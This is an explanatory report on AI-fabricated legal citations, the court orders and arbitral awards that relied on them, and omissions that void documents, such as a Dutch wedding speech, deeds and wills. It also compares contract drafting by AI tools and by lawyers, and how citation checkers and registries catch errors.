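Opponents of new rules argue that existing ones already cover the problem. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry whatever produced the citation, so it applies both to a lawyer who copied a bad reference from an old brief and to one who used a chatbot. Opponents also say that requiring a certificate about AI would add paperwork and invite arguments about what counts as AI. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for all its cases and decided against it.

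Existing powers also let judges reward candour. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view a few months later in *Lnu v. Blanche*, fining lawyers $2,500 each and suspending them from practising before it for six months. It also required their firm, but not lawyers in general, to certify its filings for two years. Lighter penalties for candour give lawyers a reason to admit errors quickly, though not all do. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose that an AI platform had produced them. The US Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had intentionally breached his duty of candour.

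The objection to these duties is that they all take effect after the filing. They did not prevent *Mata*, and the publicity about that case did not prevent its successors. Willison hoped in 2023 that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, and now calls that hope naive. Penalties also depend on somebody noticing the invented citations, and the median penalty of $3,000 may look small next to the cost of having a lawyer read every cited case. Self-represented litigants make up most of the American entries, and they have no licence to lose and often no subscription to a legal database. A certificate may not help either, because a person who signs a brief without reading the cases can also sign a certificate without reading them.

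The rising number of cases cannot settle this dispute, because without knowing N, nobody can tell how many more bad filings there would have been without penalties. *Leiske* is stronger evidence, although it is one case. The signer knew the rule, taught colleagues about AI and worked at a firm with a written policy, so more training or a clearer duty would probably have changed little. Nobody had effectively checked the brief against the cases before it went to the court. A court could require proof of that check, such as a copy of the passage that supports each citation. The filer would then have to open each case, and the opponent could check each passage in seconds.

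### How automated citation checkers work

Software can now do part of this comparison. Charlotin has built a reference checker called PelAIkan. A full check consists of up to three tests, some much more trustworthy than others.

The simplest test is to look up each citation in a database of judgments. A program finds strings that have the form of a citation, splits each into party names, court, year, volume and page, and searches for it. The program must then check that the party names match, because an invented citation can give the volume and page of a real but unrelated case. A failed search does not prove that a citation was invented, since no database holds every judgment and the citation may contain a typing error.

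A successful search can mislead too. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, the judge searched the legal database Westlaw for a quotation in a motion, and the only result was the motion itself (Will, 2025). Judgments that condemn fake cases also name them. A checker therefore has to confirm that the search result is the cited judgment, not just another document that mentions it.

The next test compares quotations with the source. The program retrieves the judgment and searches it for the quoted words, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation and allowing for the ellipses and square brackets that lawyers use to mark changes. This is ordinary text matching and needs no AI. It works only if the program has the full text and the drafter has kept the quotation marks.

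To check whether a case supports what the brief says about it, the checker extracts the proposition that the brief attributes to the case, retrieves the most relevant passages and uses a language model to assess whether they support it. This is hard even for people, because a passage may set out the losing side's argument, come from a dissent, or state a rule that has an exception two pages later. A later court may also have overruled the whole case.

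| Error | Lookup | Text comparison | Model's judgement of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case that does not exist, such as *R v J* | Finds it | Has nothing to compare | Has nothing to read |
| A false quotation from a real case | Misses it | Finds it | May find it |
| A false paraphrase of a real case, such as *Perconti* | Misses it | Misses it | May find it |

The best-known accuracy figures are for legal research tools, which have the similar task of answering questions and citing cases in support. These tools search a legal database and have a model write from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. They tested the tools in 2024, and developers have since replaced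 the underlying models several times, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

Errors from such tools still reached courts in 2026. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research tool for lawyers, and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". By Vaquill's count, roughly 30 to 40 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a product sold to the profession, and about 57 name ChatGPT or a related model. In 466, the tool is only implied or is unidentified. These counts are evidence that specialist tools can fail, but they don't measure how often that happens.

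Suppose a citation checker flags 90% of unsupported citations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. In a brief with 40 citations, one of them unsupported, it will flag about three on average. A lawyer who reads only the flagged cases avoids most of the work and has a 90% chance of finding the error. A firm that relied on the checker for a hundred such briefs would still expect to file ten with the bad citation.

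## Court orders that relied on invented cases

When a judge copies invented citations from a brief into an order, the order still binds the parties until the judge withdraws it or a higher court reverses it. A party who ignores the order risks being held in contempt. Courts in the United States, Canada and India have found that the problem can go unnoticed for months.

### A divorce in Georgia

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the first Georgia appeal of this kind, a trial judge had held a hearing and refused to reopen a divorce case, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. Watkins (2025), writing for the state's Court of Appeals, explained that the husband sued in April 2022 and notified his wife by publication, a public notice instead of papers delivered to her. The law permits this only after a diligent search for the other person. The trial court granted the divorce that July. In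 October 2023 the wife, who had moved to Texas, asked it to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not searched properly.

The husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases in her response to the wife's request, and appeared to have written the order itself. The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The lawyer did not address this, and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were fictitious or irrelevant. She cited one of the fictitious cases to support a request that the court award her client legal fees.

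On 30 June 2025 the Court of Appeals vacated (cancelled) the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allowed. It made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order, and could only speculate that AI had written the lawyer's brief. Until then the order had protected the 2022 divorce judgment from challenge. The divorce still stood pending the new hearing.

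The wife did not supply a transcript of the hearing with her appeal. Without one, appeal judges normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. The court held that the order's citation of two nonexistent cases was enough to rebut that presumption. If the order had cited real cases that did not support it, she might have lost the appeal because she had no transcript.

### Why judges sign orders that lawyers wrote

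In many American trial courts, the judge announces a decision and asks a lawyer, often the winner's, to write it up as a proposed order. This saves the court a lot of work. The judge can edit the draft or sign it as it is.

The practice weakens review because the judge no longer has to write the reasons, and writing them normally involves opening at least some of the cases. A judge who only reads the draft sees a conclusion supported by citations that may already have appeared in the winner's brief. The drafter also wants the reasons to look as strong as possible. Once the judge signs, the citations look official. Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* argues that each later reader assumes somebody else has checked them.

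On 12 September 2025, the trial judge in a Georgia murder case issued an order that relied on invented cases. It denied a new trial to Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence. A prosecutor had used AI to write both the proposed order and the brief opposing Payne's request, and had not verified the citations. According to Law & Crime, the prosecutor's draft order ran to 37 pages and the final order to 33, so somebody probably edited it without looking up the cases.

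Payne's lawyer had not noticed the fake cases either, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). The justices raised the matter themselves at Payne's appeal hearing. The order contained at least nine nonexistent or misused citations, according to *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026). In May 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court vacated the order, suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months, and barred both sides from drafting the replacement. Five weeks later, the state's Court of Appeals found at least one hallucinated case in another order drafted by a party's lawyer, according to *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026).

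Some Georgia trial judges have extended their rules on AI to proposed orders. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks such rules, lists one that a Fulton County judge issued eleven days after *Shahid*. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Emadi, 2026) requires lawyers and self-represented parties in another division of the same court to certify citations in proposed orders as well as briefs.

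In California, the losing side drafted an order that cited fake cases and could not get it overturned on appeal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) recounts *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a dispute over a divorced couple's dog. The ex-wife's side cited two fictitious cases, one of which she had found in an article on Reddit. The trial court refused the ex-husband visits and told his lawyer to write up the ruling. The lawyer put both cases into the proposed order without checking them, and the court approved it.

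The ex-husband's lawyer challenged the citations only after appealing. The ex-wife's lawyer then defended one of the cases with more invented details, including a decision date. She later explained that she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the court's record. The appeal court fined her $5,000. It agreed that judges abuse their discretion when they rely materially on fictional cases, but it upheld the order because the ex-husband's lawyer had drafted it and raised no objection at the time.

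### Two federal orders that staff drafted with AI

In October 2025 Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked two federal judges whether AI had caused errors in their orders. Both replied that it had, and that an unfinished draft had gone onto the public docket by mistake.

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals issued an opinion that let a suit by investors against CorMedix, a drug company, continue. Grassley (2025) summarised the complaints of the company's lawyers, who said the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they had never made, put false quotations into real cases and misstated how some of those cases had ended. Neals (2025) wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's rules and the law school's, and that the draft had skipped several required levels of review, including a citation-checking tool. The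 defence lawyers wrote to him on 22 July, and he withdrew the opinion. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reported that his corrected opinion in late August again refused to dismiss the suit.

Judge Henry Wingate's order of 20 July 2025 temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. According to MeriTalk, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the law and cited declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public court papers. The state's lawyers asked him to clarify the order, and he replaced it with a corrected version on 23 July. He maintained that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result.

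Wingate removed the faulty order from public view so that nobody would cite it, although a copy survives as an exhibit to a later motion. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated a later injunction by Wingate against the same law and gave the case to another judge.

| Order | Who drafted it | Who raised the error | Time in force | What it did meanwhile |
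|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* | Apparently the husband's lawyer | The wife, on appeal | At most 21 months | Kept the divorce closed to challenge |
| *Payne* | Mostly the prosecutor | The Georgia Supreme Court | Nearly 8 months | Refused a new trial for murder |
| CorMedix (Neals) | Chambers staff, including an intern | The company's lawyers | About 3 weeks | Let the investors' suit continue |
| Mississippi law (Wingate) | A law clerk | The state's lawyers | 3 days | Blocked enforcement of the law |

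The two federal orders stood the shortest time because well-resourced opponents read them soon after publication and the judges could withdraw them without an appeal. A person without a lawyer might not have known that the cases were fake, or even that an order could cite fake cases.

### Arbitrators' awards

Arbitrators are private decision-makers whom the parties agree to use instead of a court. Their awards are binding, and courts can set them aside only on narrow grounds, which do not usually include an ordinary mistake of law.

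John LaPaglia claimed in arbitration that Valve's conduct had made him overpay for computer games on its Steam platform. He lost in January 2025 and asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, partly because he believed the arbitrator had delegated the decision to AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes his evidence that the award contained details about the games industry that nobody had presented at the hearing, such as "horror elements" in the children's game Roblox. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT about the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the wording suggested AI.

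This evidence was weak because people also write clumsily and add facts from memory, and a chatbot's opinion about who wrote a paragraph proves very little. Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration for AI-fabricated citations, and that LaPaglia's petition to the court misquoted an 1853 case.

In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California never considered whether the arbitrator had used AI, because it found that it had no power to hear LaPaglia's challenge. The Federal Arbitration Act sets out how federal courts review awards but does not by itself give them that power. LaPaglia needed either an issue of federal law or, because he and Valve were from different states, more than $75,000 in dispute. Under a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, a judge looks only at the petition, not at the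 dispute behind it, so his federal antitrust claims did not count. The award was for zero dollars, and the damages he had sought came to at most $9,800.16. He argued that legal fees from a new arbitration would exceed the threshold, but he gave no figures, and the judge held that she could not have counted them anyway. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award by then.

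A challenge in Quebec succeeded because the evidence was much better. An association of residential-care operators had lost an arbitration against Santé Québec, the public health agency, over a contractual deadline. Sookman (2026) translates the Superior Court's judgment of 22 April 2026 in *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision*. None of the authorities that the arbitrator relied on for his own reasoning existed, and several of the reference numbers led to unrelated decisions. Santé Québec argued that only an expert could establish that AI had been used, but the judge found the citations sufficient proof that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and not reviewed the result. The judge did not need to guess from the style, as LaPaglia had asked the California court to do.

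The court annulled the award more than eight months after it was issued and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported annulment of an award for AI-generated reasoning.

### Whether a fake citation should cancel the order

Mixon (2026), a senior attorney at the California Court of Appeal, argues in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* that California courts should reverse any decision that rests on fabricated authority, whether or not the fabrication changed the result. Mixon reasons that appeal judges cannot review a decision whose legal basis does not exist. Automatic reversal would also spare the injured party having to prove what the judge would have done with real cases.

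Automatically setting aside these decisions would burden people who may have done nothing wrong. A party with a sound case would have to argue it again because of a mistake by a clerk or arbitrator, and the new decision might be identical, as it was in the CorMedix suit. A party who expected to lose could leave a fake citation in a proposed order and complain about it later, though *Torres Campos*, decided a month after Mixon's article, closed off that tactic. The Quebec judge also declined to adopt an automatic rule, because a faulty reference may concern a minor point, and an appeal court may find the result correct for other reasons.

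Indian courts have disagreed within a single case about how to treat a court order that relied on invented judgments. In *Gummadi Usha Rani*, a trial judge rejected objections to an official report on a disputed property and relied on four judgments that turned out to be fake. The High Court recognised that AI had generated them, but it gave a warning and decided the case on its merits. The Supreme Court was stricter in February 2026. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing "AI-Generated Fake Judgments", Terms It Misconduct* reports that it described such reliance as misconduct, and Verdictum (2026) reports that it stopped the trial court from acting on the property report while the appeal was pending. A temporary halt like this limits the harm without prejudging the appeal.

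### Rules for judges' own use of AI

Neals has put his ban on generative AI in writing. He had previously given it to staff only orally, but the intern also broke the law school's strict policy, so a clearer rule might not have prevented the error. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review each draft independently before he sees it, and staff must attach a printout of every cited case to the final draft. The printouts prove that the cases exist, and anyone about to publish a draft without them would see that it was unfinished. They would not have exposed the wrong parties or the misquoted law in his July order. To find those errors, someone had to compare the order with the case file and the statute.

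The federal judiciary has so far issued only interim guidance, dated 31 July 2025. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that the guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users independently verify all AI output. The guidance leaves judges to consider whether to disclose their use of AI. Grassley has called for formal rules.

Quebec's courts adopted firmer guidelines after the newspaper *La Presse* reported in March 2026 that a judge's decision contained fake cases. As the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, judges there may use generative AI to correct or translate text they have already written, and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence or draft reasons. This boundary may be hard to apply. For example, Wingate's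 clerk used Perplexity to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket", which involves both searching specified sources and drafting the facts.

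## A marriage void for a missing declaration, and the required words of deeds and wills

In January 2026 a Dutch court ruled that a couple who held a wedding in Zwolle the previous April had never been married, because they had not made a legally required declaration. The court found that the friend who conducted the ceremony had used ChatGPT to write his speech. The defect in the speech was an omission, so there was no invented case or other source that anyone could have looked up. A similar omission can invalidate a deed or a will.

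### The wedding in Zwolle

Dutch couples can ask a friend to act as registrar for a day. This couple wanted a relaxed ceremony and chose a close friend, while one of the municipality's registrars attended to supervise. The judgment, which the law firm Buren (2026) has published in Japanese translation, quotes the friend's speech. He asked the groom whether he promised to stand by the bride from that day on, and asked the bride whether she chose the groom again that day. The rest of his questions were about laughing, growing, teasing and hugging. He then declared them husband and wife and "a crazy couple", and congratulated them on being officially married. The English wording of the declaration comes from The Independent's *ChatGPT marriage vows ruled invalid in the Netherlands, court rules*.

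Article 1:67 of the *Dutch Civil Code* sets out what has to happen, and in what order:

| What Article 1:67 requires | What happened in Zwolle |
|---|---|
| The spouses state that they accept each other as spouses | The groom answered a question about standing by the bride, and the bride one about choosing him again |
| They state that they will faithfully fulfil all the legal duties of marriage | Nobody mentioned legal duties |
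| The registrar declares them married | The friend did so |
| The registrar draws up a marriage certificate | A certificate went onto the civil register |

According to the couple, one guest asked the municipal registrar whether the wording was right and suggested that they repeat the "I do" when they cut the cake, but the registrar told her it was fine. NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026) reports that the municipality later confirmed its registrar had seen no need to intervene. Another official discovered the error while listening to an audio recording of the ceremony. The municipality told the couple three months after the wedding, and the public prosecutor asked the court to strike the certificate from the register.

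The couple opposed this. They admitted the declaration was missing, but argued that they had intended to marry whatever the wording, according to Arab News' *Dutch couple's marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech* (2026). They also said the omission was not their fault, since either registrar could have pointed it out on the spot. At the least, they wanted to keep 19 April as their official wedding date, because it marked ten years of their relationship.

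The court held that a marriage comes into being through the declaration, so without one there was no marriage to register. Neither the couple's intention nor the officials' mistakes could make up for the missing declaration. The court considered whether the couple had said the same thing in other words, but found too little in their answers to support that. A looser wording with the same content might therefore have been valid. The court was sympathetic about the date but said it "cannot ignore the law", as translated in Courthouse News' *'I don't': AI wedding vows fall foul of Dutch law*. The couple had already married again in July, in a short ceremony at the town hall.

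Intention did not help in the opposite situation either. *JPF 2016/56* (2016), a Dutch case note, concerns a couple who had married instead of entering into a registered partnership. The court rejected the argument from mistake and refused to strike out the certificate.

After the Zwolle ruling, the couple denied that ChatGPT had written the speech. According to DutchNews' *Wedding speech was checked by ChatGPT, not written by it* (2026), they said their friend wrote it himself and only asked an AI tool whether it met the legal requirements. The court treated the use of ChatGPT as established, and its judgment mentions no objection from the couple on this point. The couple did not say what the tool answered. If their account is right, either the tool wrongly approved the text or the friend did not act on a warning.

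### Finding what is missing

The speech contained almost nothing for a fact-checker to check. Promises to laugh together are neither true nor false. The one important factual claim, that the couple were now officially husband and wife, was untrue only because the required declaration was missing. No wrong name, number or citation would have alerted a reader who did not already know the rule.

To find an omission, a checker needs a list from outside the draft. The checker lists each element the statute requires, copies next to it the words in the draft that satisfy it, and treats an empty space as an error. This works better than asking a person or an AI whether the text is valid, because a general question tends to get a general answer, like the one the municipal registrar gave at the wedding. If the guest had asked which sentence contained the promise to fulfil the legal duties of marriage,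 the registrar would have had to look for it.

The list must be correct for the country and the date, and somebody must still judge whether a loosely worded passage satisfies an element, as the Dutch court did. Fixed wording makes that judgement unnecessary. The friend could have kept his jokes if he had also read out one standard question containing the declaration.

### What a reader can check in an English deed

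The formalities for a deed in the *Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989* can serve as such a list, but most of them are acts and not words:

| Element for an individual | Where a checker can look |
|---|---|
| The document makes clear that it is a deed | The draft |
| The person making it signs, or makes a mark | The signed copy |
| A witness is present and attests the signature | The signed copy has the witness's signature, but cannot prove presence |
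| The person delivers it as a deed | What the parties and their lawyers did |

A program that reads the draft can confirm only the first element. It can also check that there is space for a witness to sign, but it cannot confirm that the witness was present. If somebody signs at the maker's direction, the Act requires two witnesses, so a signature block with space for one, which suits most deeds, may be wrong when the maker is too ill to sign.

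Words such as "executed as a deed" satisfy the first element, but they are easy to leave out in free drafting. A document headed "Agreement", with two signatures and no mention of a deed, may be an excellent contract and still not be a deed. Adding a seal does not fix this. Under the Act, sealing a document does not by itself make clear that it is a deed, so a template from before the Act could easily mislead a drafter.

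### A wrong plot on the land register

A deed can satisfy every formality and still transfer the wrong land. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 68* gives the example of a developer that transfers the wrong plot on a new estate. The guide notes that such a transfer "may be entirely registrable", since the developer owns the plot and the deed is in order. The registry has no reason to query it unless somebody points out that the buyer is living on a different plot.

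The guide contrasts this with two neighbours who agree to exchange strips of land but accidentally switch the plans, so each makes a deed to transfer land they do not own. The registry will reject both deeds because they conflict with its records. Registry staff can therefore catch a wrong description that conflicts with the register, but usually not one that conflicts only with the parties' agreement.

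A mistake in a deed is much harder to correct after registration. Before anyone applies to register the deed, the parties can alter it by hand and sign next to each change. Afterwards, they can return land only by a new transfer on the official form, TR1 for a whole title or TP1 for part of one. A deed in any other form has no effect. In one of the guide's examples, a developer attaches an outdated plan to the transfers of four houses, and the plan shows their cul-de-sac 1.5 metres from its true position. The developer then has to transfer strips of land to two of the owners, get strips back from the other two and compensate them. Mortgage lenders may have to release their claims over the strips, and other residents with rights of way over the road may also have to sign deeds.

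Under section 58 of the Land Registration Act 2002, registration can also give someone legal title to land that a deed could not have given them. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 77* calls this "statutory magic" and describes a Salvation Army chapel whose title deeds had been lost in the Second World War. The Salvation Army's chief surveyor swore a statement about the land, with a plan that included a neighbour's plot about the same size as the chapel's. The registry registered all of it, and the Salvation Army's title then passed to a new owner. The neighbour had to apply to have the plot removed from the title.

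Such an application can fail if the registered owner physically possesses the land. The register then can't be changed without that owner's consent, unless the owner's fraud or carelessness contributed to the mistake or leaving it uncorrected would be unjust. Small errors matter less, because title plans show only the general position of boundaries. In *Drake v Fripp* (2011) the parties disagreed over whether the boundary was a hedge or a fence four or five metres away. Although about an acre and a half lay between the two, the Court of Appeal treated this as a question of where the boundary had always been, so the registered owner who lost the strip had never owned it.

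HM Land Registry compensates people for losses from mistakes in the register even when nobody was at fault. But its *Practice guide 39* explains that the register contains no mistake if it accurately reproduces a faulty deed. The registrar cannot correct the deed, and the compensation scheme does not cover the loss. If the other side will not sign a new transfer, the injured party has to ask a court or tribunal for rectification.

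A mistaken discharge of a mortgage may be easier to reverse than the filing through which General Motors' lenders lost their security. Colby's *Legal notes* discusses a case in which a mortgage was restored to the register after being discharged by mistake. The restoration counted as bringing the register up to date.

In the United States, recording a deed in the public land records does not necessarily have the same effect. The Arizona Court of Appeals (2025) considered an unsigned deed, recorded in 2006, that purported to transfer a woman's interest in a house she had owned with her mother since 1978. The trial court thought that recording had made the deed valid, but the appeal judges disagreed. Arizona's statute requires the owner's signature, so anyone who compared the deed with the statute could have found the defect in a minute.

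### Strict and forgiving rules for wills

A will needs formalities more than most documents do, because its maker cannot explain it by the time anyone relies on it. Under England's Wills Act 1837, the maker must sign the will, or acknowledge the signature, before two witnesses present together, and the witnesses must sign too. On the strict approach, a will with only one witness is invalid, however clearly it expresses the dead person's wishes.

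Australian states also normally require two witnesses, but their courts can excuse a defect. In New South Wales, a document can be a will if the court is satisfied that the dead person intended it to operate as one. Hall & Wilcox's *Digital documents as Wills* (2026) describes *Wheatley v Peek*, a case about a note on the iPhone of Colin Peek, a multi-millionaire who died in August 2022. The first judge decided that the note was not a will, according to QLS Proctor's *Note on iPhone not a valid will*, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2025. In Queensland, a judge accepted as a will an unsent text message that ended with "my will" and a smiling emoji, the International Business Times reported.

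These powers save some wills that a strict rule would defeat, but somebody has to go to court to use them. *Re Walker* (2025), an Australian case, concerned whether a will had been properly signed and witnessed. The plaintiff asked the court to accept it as an informal will if it had not been. She gave evidence and called her two sisters, three of the dead person's friends and a solicitor, which was far more expensive than finding two witnesses when the will was signed.

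A court's power to excuse a missing witness does not let it correct a will that leaves the house to the wrong person. Whether a court can correct a will's content also depends on local law. Cole Schotz's *The Risks of Using Artificial Intelligence to Draft Wills and Testamentary Devices* reports that a New Jersey appeal court held in February 2026 that judges there may rewrite a will to correct a mistake, given clear and convincing proof.

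The best argument for leniency is that a dead person cannot correct a defective will. The Zwolle couple lost their wedding date but were able to marry three months later with the right words. Peek could not have signed a new will, so a strict rule would have given his estate to people he may not have chosen. The argument for strictness is that witnesses make forgery and pressure harder, and a clear rule keeps most families out of court. An AI drafting tool does not change either argument much, since it can print the instructions for witnesses but cannot make anyone follow them.

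### AI-drafted deeds and wills in court

No known court ruling concerns a deed or will drafted by a language model. The nearest case involves older software. Colin Biggers & Paisley (2023) describe a New South Wales woman who used Safewill, an online service that generated a will from her answers to a questionnaire. The way she completed the will did not meet the usual formal requirements, and this, rather than the software's wording, caused her family's problem.

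Chatbots have appeared in disputes about death and inheritance, but only in supporting text. In a case published by Queensland Judgments, a man representing himself in a dispute over his father's estate relied on citations invented by AI. Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin* reports that two witnesses in an English burial dispute admitted using ChatGPT to tidy the grammar and spelling of their statements.

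The lack of rulings is weak evidence that AI-drafted deeds and wills are sound. ChatGPT became available in November 2022, and most people who have used it to write a will are presumably still alive. A defective deed, like the Arizona one, may also go unnoticed until the land is next sold or somebody disputes the title.

### What forms, notaries and registries cost

People who do not want to rely on free drafting have three main alternatives, and each one covers some errors better than others.

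| Method | Cost to the user | Missing required words | Wrong plot, name or share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free drafting, with or without AI | Little or nothing at first | No protection | No protection |
| Fixed official form | Usually free to download, though registration has a fee | Good protection if the user completes every part | Little protection |
| Notary | A professional fee | Good protection | Some, if the notary questions the client |
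| Registry check | Part of the registration process, but queries cause delay | Good protection for what the registry examines | Only if it conflicts with the register |

A fixed form works because it already contains the required words. England's TR1, for example, includes an instruction for the person transferring the land to execute it as a deed. An AI tool that fills in an official form therefore has far fewer ways to invalidate the document than one that writes a deed from scratch. It can still enter the wrong title number in the first box, and the form cannot show whether that number belongs to the land the buyer paid for.

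Notaries in the Netherlands and many other civil-law countries are independent legal professionals who prepare certain deeds and wills, check who is signing and explain the contents. The explanation gives the client a chance to say that the document is not what they meant, which neither a form nor a registry provides.

Professional wording is not always expensive. In 2025, Oldenzaal, a town in the same province as Zwolle, listed a free marriage, a simple ceremony for €180 and an elaborate one for €750. It also lets couples bring a relative or acquaintance as registrar, as the Zwolle couple did.

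Registry checks come last, after the parties have signed. When an application is incomplete or wrongly drawn, HM Land Registry sends a "requisition", which the Law Gazette defines as a formal request for information. Legal Futures' *Land Registry data puts spotlight on law firm errors* lists common avoidable causes, including incomplete deeds, incorrect signing or witnessing, and names that do not match. From October 2025 to March 2026 the registry sent 78,894 requisitions it considered fully avoidable on 1.6 million applications, a rate of 4.9%, according to Today's Conveyancer's *Fully avoidable requisitions down 7% on 1.6m applications, says HMLR*. Most of the applicants with the highest rates were law firms.

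It is unclear whether the rate of avoidable requisitions is rising or falling. HM Land Registry's *A new avoidable requisitions dataset is now available* (2026) says that rates fell by 7% over the six months, but Today's Conveyancer's *HMLR publishes avoidable requisitions data in bid to cut costs and delays* gave a rate of 4.6% for the previous six months, which would mean a rise. The registry also admits that it sometimes sends requisitions unnecessarily. It has announced automated checks that should save firms the delay by catching common mistakes before they submit an application (HM Land Registry, 2025).

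These figures include only the errors that registry staff noticed, so none of them is a catch rate. If staff registered a transfer of the wrong plot without a query, the transfer counts as an application with no avoidable error.

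## Contracts drafted by AI and by lawyers, compared

Most contracts need no witness, notary or registry, so they often bind the parties without anyone outside the deal having read them. Whether AI makes these contracts riskier depends partly on how often lawyers make mistakes when drafting them. Researchers have only recently begun to measure the error rates of AI and lawyers.

### A drafting test from 2025

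LegalBenchmarks.ai, a project led by the lawyer Anna Guo, published a comparison of contract drafting by AI tools and lawyers in September 2025. LawNext, a legal technology news site, called it the first comprehensive comparison. Practising lawyers contributed 30 drafting tasks. Some asked for a standard clause, others for a template adapted to new facts or a custom clause for an unusual deal. Guo's team gave the tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience, and collected 450 drafts. Six of the tools were general products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and seven were made for lawyers.

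A draft counted as reliable only if it followed the instructions without making unstated assumptions, stated every material fact correctly, and used the right legal principles and terms. HumanSignal, which supplied the testing platform, reports in *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark* that two language models judged each draft against criteria lawyers had helped to write, and that lawyers ruled on the drafts where the models disagreed and spot-checked others. If both models missed the same error, a lawyer would have found it only by chance. Models trained on similar text may well share blind spots, which would favour the AI drafts.

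| Who drafted | Share of first drafts that were reliable |
|---|---|
| Lawyers, overall | 56.7% |
| Best lawyer | 70% |
| General AI tools, average | 58.3% |
| Legal AI tools, average | 57.6% |
| Best tool (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 73.3% |
| Weakest tool | 44% |

If the best tool and the best lawyer each attempted all 30 tasks, the tool passed 22 and the lawyer passed 21. The 95% confidence interval for the tool's true pass rate would then run from about 56% to 86%. Which of the 13 tools ranked first also depended partly on luck. The study is decent evidence that the leading tools of 2025 were about as reliable as experienced lawyers on short tasks, but it cannot show that the best tool drafts better than the best lawyer.

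The AI tools and the lawyers made different mistakes. One task called for a 10% penalty clause. Every AI tool wrote 10%, but one lawyer wrote 9%, an error that nobody could find by reading the clause alone. In another task, the drafter had to combine a template, a term sheet and some emails, and one party's details appeared only in a screenshot. Only the human draft included all of those details. Every AI draft had missing or inaccurate company information, which could bind the wrong company.

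The legal AI tools also gave explicit warnings in 83% of their drafts for tasks with high legal risk, such as drafting a penalty clause that a New York court might not enforce. The general tools did so in 55%, and the lawyers never did. These warnings help readers who would not otherwise know about the risk. But a draft with a warning can still contain the bad clause, so someone has to decide what to do about it and delete the warning before the parties sign.

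The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task and the tools took seconds, which leaves time to check the tools' drafts. Many lawyers seem willing to start from an imperfect draft. Guo's team surveyed 72 lawyers who use AI at work. Of these, 55% were comfortable with accuracy below 90%, and only 6% wanted 100%. When asked what would make them use AI more, 35% chose easier verification and 21% chose better accuracy.

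### Newer models and longer tasks

The 2025 scores are out of date because developers have since replaced the models tested. No known later test has repeated the comparison with lawyers on the same tasks. The 2026 tests mostly score models against checklists or reference answers.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which introduces a small model for Japanese law, describes a test that is closer to the real job of drafting. A model receives a term sheet, which lists the agreed points, and writes the whole contract. The grader then checks whether the contract consistently implements each row of the term sheet. A version of the paper's model with extra training on contracts scored 0.829 out of 1, the best result among open models.

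The same version scored only 0.240 on a companion test of contract review, in which the model reads a clause proposed by the other side, lists the risks for its client and suggests a revision. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model that also served as the grader, covered 0.478 of the expected points. Those points came from an official commentary, so sensible points missing from it earned nothing. Even so, the gap between the drafting and review scores is a reason not to assume that a model that drafts well will also be good at finding problems in someone else's clause.

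A whole contract is also less likely to be right than a single row. At a score of 0.829 per row, a contract based on a 20-row term sheet would be entirely right only about 2% of the time if errors were independent.

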